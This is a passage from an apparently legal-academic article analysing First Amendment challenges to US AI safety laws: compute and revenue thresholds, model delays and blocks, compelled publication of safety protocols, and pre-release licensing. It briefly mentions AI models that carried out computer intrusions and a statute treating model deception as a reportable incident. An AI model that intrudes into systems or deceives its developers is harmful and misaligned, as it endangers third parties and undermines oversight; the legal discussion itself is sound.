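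A compute threshold should survive the comparison with Cincinnati's distinction. That distinction had no connection to safety or appearance, while training compute has at least a loose connection to what a model can do. Cincinnati also left almost all of its problem in place, whereas the state laws address a substantial part of theirs by covering the companies whose models carried out the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere in 2026. The Court said in *TikTok* that a government may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

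A court would suspect a pretext if the omitted developers were the ones whose models expressed opinions the legislature liked. A compute threshold doesn't suggest this, since a developer's political views do not affect how much computing power it uses. SB 53's findings give an ordinary reason for the gap, which is that the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later and that it might then need to pass another law. This acknowledgment mostly helps the state, because it shows that legislators noticed the gap and had a reason for leaving it, though a challenger can quote it as an admission.

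That explanation will become less convincing if California never acts on it. The 1997 *Turner* decision allowed the government to rely on evidence it gathered after passing a law, and a developer could ask a court to consider later evidence that a threshold no longer corresponds to danger. A state that still used the 10^26 threshold in 2030 would need a better defense than the one available now.

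### Why revenue is a separate question

A company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A startup with $2 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train a model as powerful as Google's, but California would not require it to adopt a safety protocol.

The revenue threshold makes more sense as a way to limit the law's burden than as a measure of risk. A fixed cost that a large company would barely notice might keep a small one from releasing a model at all, so exempting small developers reduces how much speech the law could prevent. A state should defend the threshold on that ground, which is relevant to the requirement in *Ward* that a law not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

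The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) says that the bill's authors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, to address opponents' concerns. A challenger could cite this history to argue that lobbying determined who was covered. That may be true, but legislators often compromise with industry, and a compromise over cost is not evidence of hostility to anyone's speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down an ink and paper tax that fell on only a few large papers. Newspaper cases like this one would help a developer attack a threshold based on size, but only if a court first accepted that building models is enough like publishing.

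Coverage also depends on which revenue counts. The state laws count everything a developer and its affiliates earn, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would qualify as a large developer. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered technology, so a rich company that gave away a powerful model would not be covered. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or noncommercial use. These exclusions spare researchers, but they also leave out free models that can be as dangerous as paid ones.

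### Capability triggers and periodic updates

A legislature could instead apply a duty whenever a model shows a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a practice network without help. This would match the danger much more closely than compute does, and it would cover a small distilled model with the same capability. But nobody knows whether a model has the capability until somebody tests it, so a law based on capability alone would have to make every developer test, including the many that never come near the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations in training.

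A compute threshold also has an advantage under the First Amendment, because an official can count training operations without considering anything a model writes. A trigger based on whether a model gives good instructions for making a weapon would revive the argument that the law is content-based, this time because of how it determines who is covered.

The most defensible design probably uses compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine which models need safeguards or a delay. The enacted laws already do this loosely, through the capability thresholds that large developers set in their protocols. A legislature could reduce the remaining gap by also covering a smaller model after a test or an incident reveals a dangerous capability, without requiring every small developer to test in advance.

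Any threshold needs updating over time. A threshold in dollars rises automatically when measured in operations, because $100 million buys more of them as chips get cheaper. Better training methods also let a developer do more with each operation, so a dollar threshold may miss even more of the dangerous models than a fixed count of operations would. A legislature might try to correct for this by regulating effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. That is sensible in principle, but a statute could hardly use it while estimates of the gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

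The laws and bills give the job of updating the thresholds to different bodies. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 while keeping the $100 million floor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but the final law only has California's Department of Technology recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's new office can recommend updates in its annual reports from 2028. In both states, the existing threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

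The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest in the other direction. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. This would keep the thresholds up to date, but the Secretary could consider any factor the Secretary "determines relevant," which is enough discretion to change the definitions to cover a company because the administration disliked its chatbot. Congress could lower that risk by letting the Secretary change only the numbers, and only after publishing evidence that the new ones track dangerous capability better.

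## Alternative channels when a model is delayed or blocked

Some safety duties keep a model from the public, for a few weeks or permanently. Even if such a duty is narrowly tailored, *Ward* would require it to leave open ample alternative channels, meaning other adequate ways to communicate. None of *O'Brien*'s four requirements concerns alternative channels, so a state could argue that a court need not consider them.

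### When courts consider alternatives

The Supreme Court usually considers alternative channels when a law limits when, where or how people speak, as it did with the concerts in *Ward* and the tents in *Clark*. It usually leaves them out when a law regulates conduct or a business and affects speech only as a side effect. The opinions in *O'Brien*, *Turner*, *TikTok* and *Paxton* do not separately discuss them.

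This pattern has exceptions. In *Arcara*, the Court refused to apply *O'Brien* to the closure of an adult bookstore but still noted that the owners could sell the same books elsewhere. Justice Harlan's reservation in *O'Brien* would also protect a speaker whom a conduct law cut off from a significant audience.

Writers on AI have used both versions of the test. Salib and colleagues defended SB 1047 under O'Brien's requirements alone, so they had no need to discuss alternative channels. Sunstein lists a pause on AI among content-neutral restrictions and would apply the test from *Ward*, including its requirement of alternative channels. His example of a restriction that would fail is a law letting people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 p.m.

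Sunstein's approach fits a delay better, because a delay limits when people can use a model to communicate. A duty to test a model and record the results has no such effect, so a court would have little reason to ask about alternative channels. But it would probably ask about them if a state planned to hold back releases.

### What makes an alternative adequate

*City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986) sets a low bar for alternative channels. Renton barred adult cinemas within 1,000 feet of any home, church, park or school, which left them 520 acres, a little over five percent of the city. The cinema owners argued that other businesses already occupied some of this land and that almost none of the rest was for sale or rent. The Supreme Court held that they had to compete in the property market like everyone else. The city only had to give them a reasonable opportunity to open and run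 a cinema, even if the remaining sites were worse for business.

The Court was much stricter in *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, banned almost all signs at people's homes, including Margaret Gilleo's small window sign calling for peace in the Persian Gulf. The city suggested that Gilleo use handbills, phone calls, newspaper advertisements or bumper stickers instead. The Court unanimously found these inadequate because a sign at home costs almost nothing, shows who holds the opinion, and reaches neighbors who may be much harder to reach any other way. Unlike Renton, which had only restricted where cinemas could operate, Ladue had closed off nearly all of a distinctive medium.

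*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) applied similar concerns to the internet. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that let minors join. Lester Packingham broke this law by posting on Facebook to celebrate a dismissed traffic ticket. The state's highest court upheld the law because he could still use other sites, such as the Paula Deen Network, where people swap recipes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law forbids you from using Facebook* reprints a brief filed in the case, in which Eugene Volokh and three students compared this reasoning to "a parody" of the proper analysis. They argued that a substitute is inadequate if it changes the message, costs much more or misses the intended audience.

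The Supreme Court struck the law down. Justice Kennedy described social media as one of the most important places for people to exchange views. But he rested the decision on narrow tailoring and did not rule on whether other sites, such as recipe sites, were adequate substitutes. *Packingham* therefore shows that the Court is suspicious of laws that close major online forums, but the Court did not say how good the alternatives must be.

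Lower courts disagree about how well the alternatives must reach a speaker's intended audience, which could affect the three state safety laws differently. According to the brief, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a Chicago rule that kept an author from selling his book outside the Blackhawks' hockey stadium, because bookstores and the internet would not have reached the team's fans as effectively. The federal appeals court for New York let the city keep protesters out of sight and hearing of the delegates to the 2004 Republican convention. The federal appeals court for California has ruled both ways. It protected antiwar activists in boats who wanted guests at a naval parade to see them, but later upheld a ban on printed messages on school clothes, partly because students could still talk to each other.

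### The right to receive information

Users of a blocked model would often complain as readers who had lost a source of information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for Corliss Lamont even though he could have received his copy of the *Peking Review* by returning a postcard. So the government cannot always defend an obstacle by showing that a reader can get around it. But the law in *Lamont* singled out communist propaganda, and the Court expected that people would be afraid to ask for it. A delay that covers every frontier model, regardless of the content it produces, does not single out a kind of speech or make readers afraid to request it.

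*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) dealt with alternatives more directly. The government argued that the professors who had invited Ernest Mandel lost nothing by his exclusion, since they could read his books or speak to him by telephone. The Court disagreed because live debate and questioning may have qualities that those substitutes lack. It accepted that alternatives might matter in weighing the professors' interest against the government's, but declined to hold that they eliminated the professors' interest. The professors still lost because of the government's broad power over immigration. Barthold calls the case "a wash" for the right to receive information.

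A user of a blocked model could adapt the professors' argument and say that a state should not assume a library is an adequate substitute for a chatbot, because a published article can't answer follow-up questions. However, most delays would leave older chatbots available, and those can answer follow-up questions too.

### Developers

A developer whose model is delayed can usually keep selling its older ones, publish its research and criticize the government. It may also be able to release the new model to a few customers. OpenAI did most of this in June 2026, when it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the federal government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies and that OpenAI objected to the process in its blog post announcing the release.

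The developer mainly loses revenue and its lead over competitors, and under *Renton*, a commercial disadvantage does not make the alternative channels inadequate. If the developer's speech claim rests on the values it trained into the model, an older model will often express much the same values. The claim is stronger for a startup whose first model is restricted, because it has no older model to offer.

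### People who build on open weights

Suppose a state bans the release of a model's weights but allows hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own computers and people send it prompts. Most people who only want answers would hardly notice. People who build on open-weight models would lose more, because they could no longer run the model privately, study how it works inside or retrain it in ways the developer dislikes.

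Hosted access is a poor substitute for studying weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that hosted users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Prompting the model cannot provide the same evidence as examining its weights, so a scientist who wants to publish an analysis of them could compare the ban to the one in *Ladue*. A state could partly meet this objection by letting vetted researchers examine the weights at a secure site.

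Hosted access is also easier to lose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the models. For many projects, older open-weight models would be good enough. A political group that wants to train a chatbot on its own platform could probably use last year's weights.

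### Users

The June order gives some idea of what users keep and lose when a model is blocked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Rival companies' existing models also remained available. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the order.

Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 over the loss of Fable 5. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it could never recover the lost ground. That is a serious business injury, but losing a programming tool does not necessarily prevent a company from communicating. A journalist who had been using the model to search thousands of leaked documents would have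 a better speech claim, though a court would still want to know how much worse the available models were at the same job.

Rival models are weaker alternatives when the government restricts several companies at once. From June 26 to July 1, the general public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. A court should consider what people can use during a delay. The order to Anthropic shows that a partial restriction can become a total one if the developer has no practical way to separate its users.

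### Four restrictions compared

| Restriction | What remains available | What people lose | Are the alternatives adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay | Older models, rivals' models, published research | Early use of the new model | Almost certainly |
| Indefinite delay until the model passes a test | The same | Use of the new model for an unknown period | Probably, if developers can realistically pass |
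| Ban on releasing weights, with hosted access allowed | The hosted model and older open weights | Private use, inspection and free modification | For most people; doubtful for those who study weights |
| Permanent block | Older models and any rivals' models that the law allows | Everything the blocked model does better | Probably, for one model; much less likely for a whole class |

The 30-day figure comes from the White House's 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before developers released them to other trusted partners. An earlier version proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, so a compulsory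 30-day delay remains hypothetical.

GPT-5.6's release dates show roughly how much users could lose from such a delay. After the limited release on June 26, OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, as Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so GPT-5.6 was its newest generally available model for at most 144 days. If the government had held GPT-5.6 back for another 30 days without delaying its successor, users would have lost at least a fifth of that time, and with a 90-day hold they would have lost more than three-fifths.

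A law that delayed every model by 30 days would do less damage than these fractions suggest. Users would always be a month behind, but they would have just as long to use each model before the next one arrived. People who rely on open-weight models already tolerate a lag of several months, at least in hacking ability. A review may also add little delay if it runs while the developer is still doing its own tests. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited release.

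A challenger could reply by citing *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly causes irreparable injury. That assumes someone has lost such a freedom, which is the point in dispute if adequate alternatives remain. The reply is stronger when speech has a deadline, as when a campaign volunteer gets a better translation tool a week after the election.

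An indefinite delay is harder to judge in advance because nobody knows how long it will last. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the company postponed its own model in November to improve its safeguards and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic's customers have no First Amendment complaint because the amendment restricts only the government. If a statute required the delay, six weeks would be nearly as easy to defend as 30 days, but two years would start to look like a permanent block. Users would also have a weaker complaint if rival developers had passed the test and released comparable models. Whether officials must decide by a deadline is a separate licensing question.

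### Whether an older model is good enough

The strongest objection to this is that earlier models cannot provide all the information a better one can. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools from users" and others who need them. A new model might correctly explain a patient's rare disease when every older model gets it wrong. For that patient, an older chatbot is a different and worse source of information and cannot replace the new model, much as Mandel's books could not replace questioning him in person.

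The state would reply that the First Amendment protects the ability to communicate but does not guarantee the best tool for it. In *Ward*, the Court let New York limit the volume of concerts even though louder music reaches more people. In *Heffron v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (1981), it let a state fair confine the sale and distribution of literature to fixed booths, although the society's members could have reached more visitors by walking through the crowd. Salib and colleagues similarly argue that tools for expression receive weaker protection than speech itself.

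This reply is convincing for people who use a model to write. An essayist with last year's model can still publish the same opinion to the same readers, perhaps after more editing. The reply is less convincing for people who want information that only the new model can provide, because using an older model limits what they can learn.

Barthold cites *Smith v. California* to reject the idea that readers have a right only to whatever information remains after the government regulates AI companies. But *Smith* concerned booksellers' liability for the contents of their books, not a content-neutral delay. When a law is content-neutral, *Ward* expressly allows the government to close some channels if the remaining ones are adequate. Barthold's argument works better against a law that controls which answers a model may give.

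Much therefore depends on how broadly a court defines the medium. If the medium is AI chatbots in general, delaying one model closes very little of it, but if the medium is models with a particular advanced ability, a rule that holds back every such model closes it completely. *Ladue* supports the broader definition, since the Court considered home signs as a group rather than Gilleo's particular sign. *TikTok* also helps the state, because the Court upheld an effective ban on one enormous platform without asking where its users would go. But since the Court did not address that question, the case does not settle it.

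The broader definition will become harder to defend if a block lasts years. A month into a block, an older model may be nearly as good as the new one, but a permanent limit on capability would leave the public with the same old models while governments and developers used much better ones. At some point, those old models would be as poor a substitute as the recipe site that North Carolina's court offered in place of Facebook.

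Courts apply much more demanding scrutiny to a law that leaves inadequate alternatives, as Volokh notes in introducing the brief on The Volokh Conspiracy. Such a law might still survive that scrutiny if the model had repeatedly given testers working plans for a mass-casualty weapon, but the state would need much stronger evidence than it would for a 30-day delay.

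## Duties to publish safety protocols

The First Amendment objection to a duty to publish a safety protocol is that it compels a company to speak. The Supreme Court has held that compelling speech raises the same constitutional concern as forbidding it. Alternative channels of communication hardly matter here because the duty does not keep any model from the public.

A duty to adopt a safety protocol mostly regulates conduct, so a court could review it under O'Brien or find that it burdens no speech. A duty to publish the protocol also compels speech, because the statute requires the developer to address the public on listed topics. A law that prescribes what a speaker must say is normally content-based and therefore outside O'Brien. To avoid strict scrutiny, a state would have to show either that the compelled speech is incidental to a rule about conduct or that it is commercial speech.

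### Publication as a by-product of regulating conduct

A state arguing that a duty to publish is incidental to regulating conduct would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*. A federal statute cut off funding to universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. Law schools that sent e-mails or posted notices for law firms therefore had to do the same for the Army, and they objected that this compelled them to speak. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that a notice telling students when and where to meet a recruiter is speech, but held that compelling it was "plainly incidental" to regulating how schools treat recruiters. He compared the statute to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign but is still not a regulation of speech. The Court added that the statute would satisfy *O'Brien* anyway.

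California could argue that publishing a protocol is similarly incidental to following it, since nobody can hold a developer to a promise without knowing what it promised. But the Attorney General could check compliance from a private copy. SB 53's findings also list transparency as a goal, so the legislature wanted publication partly for its own sake, whereas Congress in *FAIR* cared about the e-mails only as a way to get recruits.

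*Chiles*, the 2026 conversion therapy case, makes the argument harder. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Supreme Court asked whether a law restricts speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content. A statute that lists the topics a document must cover fits neither description well. A state can reply that Colorado chose between viewpoints, while the safety laws let developers write what they think. This difference is real, but it probably does not make a public account of catastrophic risk comparable to a notice about a meeting room. *FAIR* is more useful for short factual filings, such as the ownership and contact statements that New York and Illinois require.

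### Central Hudson, Zauderer and NIFLA

A state could also argue that the disclosures are commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. In *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities advertising to promote electricity use. It held that a government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product only if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction is no more extensive than necessary. The Court has since read the last condition to require only a reasonable fit, so the test is about as strict as the O'Brien test.

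*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for some disclosure requirements. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

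The Court read that exception narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Justice Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. He treated the notice as content-based, which normally leads to strict scrutiny, but found it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. A second notice, for unlicensed centers, failed even the *Zauderer* test. Thomas also wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

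Courts have since disagreed about what makes a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. It later rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). Some judges would also confine *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a state should not count on *Zauderer* to uphold any statement it requires developers to make on that subject.

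### Two California laws that compelled opinions

California lost two cases in 2024 over laws that required technology companies to report on their own practices. One law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year. They had to state whether and how their terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, describe any policies on that content, and count the posts they had flagged in each category. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith held for the Ninth Circuit that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment.

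California defended AB 587 as a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" A report would reveal, for instance, whether a company considered posts about election fraud to be misinformation. Smith regarded that as a political opinion, and the company's having already written it into a policy did not make it commercial speech. Customers' possible interest in the opinion did not make it commercial either. If it did, he reasoned, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations. He applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have asked for less, perhaps a sample of removed posts.

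Two parts of the opinion bear directly on safety protocols. Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, and he allowed a facial challenge because every covered company faced the same compelled statements. A developer might therefore find it easier to bring a facial challenge against a publication duty than against a whole safety law, which applies to many different activities.

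The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to report on whether the design could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It objected that the state was making companies give opinions on which content harms children and then act on those opinions, which came close to making them censors for the state.

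But the court also remarked that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be unobjectionable. The design code was a problem because the risk it covered was children's exposure to disfavored speech. That distinction considerably helps the case for the AI safety laws, at least for reports on hacking. Reporting whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen comes closer to judging content.

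### xAI's suits in California and Colorado

The closest case so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The law requires developers of publicly available generative models to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, the topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them.

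When Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, he concluded that it probably regulated commercial speech, because it gave people information that would help them choose between models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, a customer might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data. xAI argued that California really wanted to influence its models' opinions by exposing "biases" in their training data. Bernal traced that language to a labor federation that had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the statute.

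Bernal said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson*, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He thought xAI might still win because it could later prove that the summaries were of little use or that the law required more than necessary.

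On appeal, California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually litigates against government restrictions on speech, filed a brief on California's side. It argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. xAI asked the court on November 18, 2026 to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

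In xAI's suit over Colorado's original AI Act, the two sides jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it agreed without considering whether xAI was likely to win. The pause is therefore not a First Amendment victory for xAI.

### Emissions figures and risk forecasts

A more recent ruling on climate disclosure may matter more to the safety laws than AB 2013 does. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to California's SB 253, which requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261, which requires them to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the result a partial victory for the business groups that sued.

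The panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these figures to "product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may indicate a risk to investors. The majority treated the figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the *Zauderer* standard would have been enough. It cited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It also rejected the argument that California should have made its own estimates.

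The panel came to the opposite conclusion about disclosing emissions from elsewhere in a company's supply chain. These emissions depend on what suppliers and customers do, and the majority thought the disclosures too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech. The disclosure requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.

All of SB 261 did too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to assess how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority regarded these as value-laden judgments on a contested political subject, even though each company could reach its own conclusions.

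*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, and WilmerHale expected further appeals. While it stands, it should help California defend AB 2013 against xAI, because a Ninth Circuit panel normally has to follow an earlier panel's published decision, and most of the law's twelve topics are facts about the developer's own product. The ruling is much less favorable to SB 53, which requires developers to disclose forecasts as well as facts.

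### Facts, plans and judgments in the state safety laws

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 each compel different kinds of statements, and a court could uphold some of these requirements and block others.

| Required statement | Type | Who receives it | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Fact | The public | Strong under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
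| Test results and the role of outside evaluators | Mostly fact | The public | Probably valid under *Central Hudson* |
| Critical safety incidents | Mostly fact | State officials | Probably valid |
| Safety protocol | Plan, with some judgment | The public | Probably valid where it describes procedures |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Judgment | The public | Most exposed to strict scrutiny |
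| Summary of risks from internal use | Judgment | State officials | Disputed |
| Audit report (Illinois) | Fact about compliance; judgment about controls | The public | Mixed |

The factual statements are the easiest to defend. Which tests a developer ran and what happened are facts about its own operations, like a factory's emissions, and they help a hospital or a bank decide whether to buy access to the model. Some facts require a little judgment, though. Under New York's law, a model's deception counts as an incident only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a developer could fairly call that judgment an opinion.

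A protocol is harder to classify because it mainly describes what the developer intends to do. Where it names the staff who review test results or explains how the company protects unreleased weights, it resembles a platform's terms of service, and customers may rely on it. But the statutes also require a developer to explain how it would guard against a catastrophe it may consider science fiction. Under SB 261, companies similarly had to fit their strategy to a danger that some of them doubted. The developer may say in its protocol that it thinks the danger is remote, but after *Sanchez* that may not be enough for a court to uphold the requirement.

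The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are the most vulnerable to challenge. They are predictions, and President Trump's dismissal of AI safety warnings shows that the subject is politically contested. A challenger could add that the risk of misuse depends on what other people do with a model, much as supply-chain emissions depend on other companies. The state has decent answers, because the assessment concerns the developer's own product, the statutes define the harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, and nobody has to predict legislation or say what society should do about AI. *NetChoice* leaves room for risk reports of this kind. Still, a court that followed *Sanchez* closely could apply strict scrutiny, and the state would then have to explain why publishing the test results alone isn't enough.

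Illinois raises a further problem because it makes the developer publish an auditor's report on the developer's failings. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court held that California could not make a utility include a critic's newsletter with its bills. Unlike a critic, an auditor is supposed to be neutral, and public companies have long had to publish audited accounts. Illinois can probably defend requiring publication of the auditor's findings on whether the developer ran the tests it promised. The auditor's opinion of the company's internal controls is less purely factual, so requiring its publication may be harder to defend.

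*Sanchez* does not bind courts in New York or Illinois. The federal appeals court for New York has applied *Zauderer* generously, for example when it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The federal appeals court for Illinois has been stricter about subjective labels. In 2006 it rejected a state law that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion.

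Legislators could lower the risk by requiring more facts and fewer conclusions, as Sokhansanj and Arnold advise for AI transparency laws in general. A statute could require the developer to publish which dangerous capabilities it tested for, how many times it ran each test, whether the model crossed the developer's own thresholds, and which safeguards it then added. The drawback is that raw scores mean little to most readers, and the developer's overall judgment of the danger may be the most informative part of the report.

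### Reporting to an agency instead

Confidential reports are still subject to the First Amendment, though they seem less intrusive than public ones. A developer that reports an incident only to an agency does not have to criticize its own product to customers or give competitors useful details. When California argued in *NetChoice* that the design-code reports would stay private, the Ninth Circuit answered that companies still had to create them. The court relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that charities give California's Attorney General the names of their major donors. That case concerned freedom of association, and the state lost partly because it rarely used the lists to start investigations. An agency that collected incident reports and never acted on them would be open to a similar challenge.

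Reporting duties are easier to defend when they concern products on the market. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price information to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs, according to the Supreme Court petition of the industry group PhRMA (2026). It again left open whether *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* applied.

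The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use do not fit that reasoning neatly, because no customer is deciding whether to buy a model that a company uses only for its own work. A state could borrow from *Sanchez* and argue that investors care whether a company's models might break into other people's computers, but it would do better to defend the summaries as part of supervising dangerous conduct, like requiring a chemical plant to report a leak. *FAIR* is more persuasive here than for public documents, since the agency needs the information to do its job and the state is not using the developer to deliver a message to the public.

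If a court applied strict scrutiny, a developer could also argue that confidential reporting, which the same statutes already use, is a less restrictive alternative to publication. The state would then have to show what the public can do with the information that an agency cannot. Customers can take their business elsewhere, outside researchers can spot a badly designed test, and voters can judge whether the agency is doing enough. Under *Central Hudson*, those reasons would probably be sufficient.

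A state could also publish the information itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of donations reached charity. It suggested that the state instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file. SB 53 takes this approach for incidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the incident reports it receives. A state that lost a case over risk summaries could extend this approach to test results, and any warning to the public would then be in the state's own words.

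## Pre-release testing and approval as licensing of speech

A duty to publish a safety protocol compels a developer to speak, while a duty to get permission before releasing a model can prevent the developer from speaking, so the Supreme Court's cases on prior restraint become relevant. A prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that forbids expression before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, and they have struck some down for their procedures alone, without doubting that the government had a good reason to regulate.

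### Why passing O'Brien may not be enough

Suppose Congress bars the release of any frontier model until the Secretary of Commerce finds it safe. If the danger is real, the law is content-neutral, and it burdens no more speech than safety requires, it passes the O'Brien test. The Secretary could still leave one company's application unanswered for eight months because its chatbot mocks the president. The company would have no refusal to appeal and could not prove why its application was delayed. Its competitors would notice, and some would tone down their own chatbots before applying.

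A court applying O'Brien examines the law's justification and fit, which are sound in this example. Under the licensing cases, a court instead examines how much discretion the law gives the official who decides and how soon a judge can intervene.

Concern about licensing speech is centuries old. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required a licenser to approve books before anyone could print them, and it capped the number of master printers. The cap is the closer parallel to AI licensing because it controlled the means of producing text, regardless of what the text said.

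### The film censor, the newsracks and the park

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at the Baltimore theater he ran without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him for this, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

Justice Brennan objected to the procedure. Maryland set no deadline for the board, and if the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that revealed the timing, the first judge took four months to rule and the appeal took six. Many exhibitors would sooner give up than fight that long over one film. Brennan therefore required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Before a judge rules,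 the censor may hold the film back only for a brief period set by law. The court must decide promptly.

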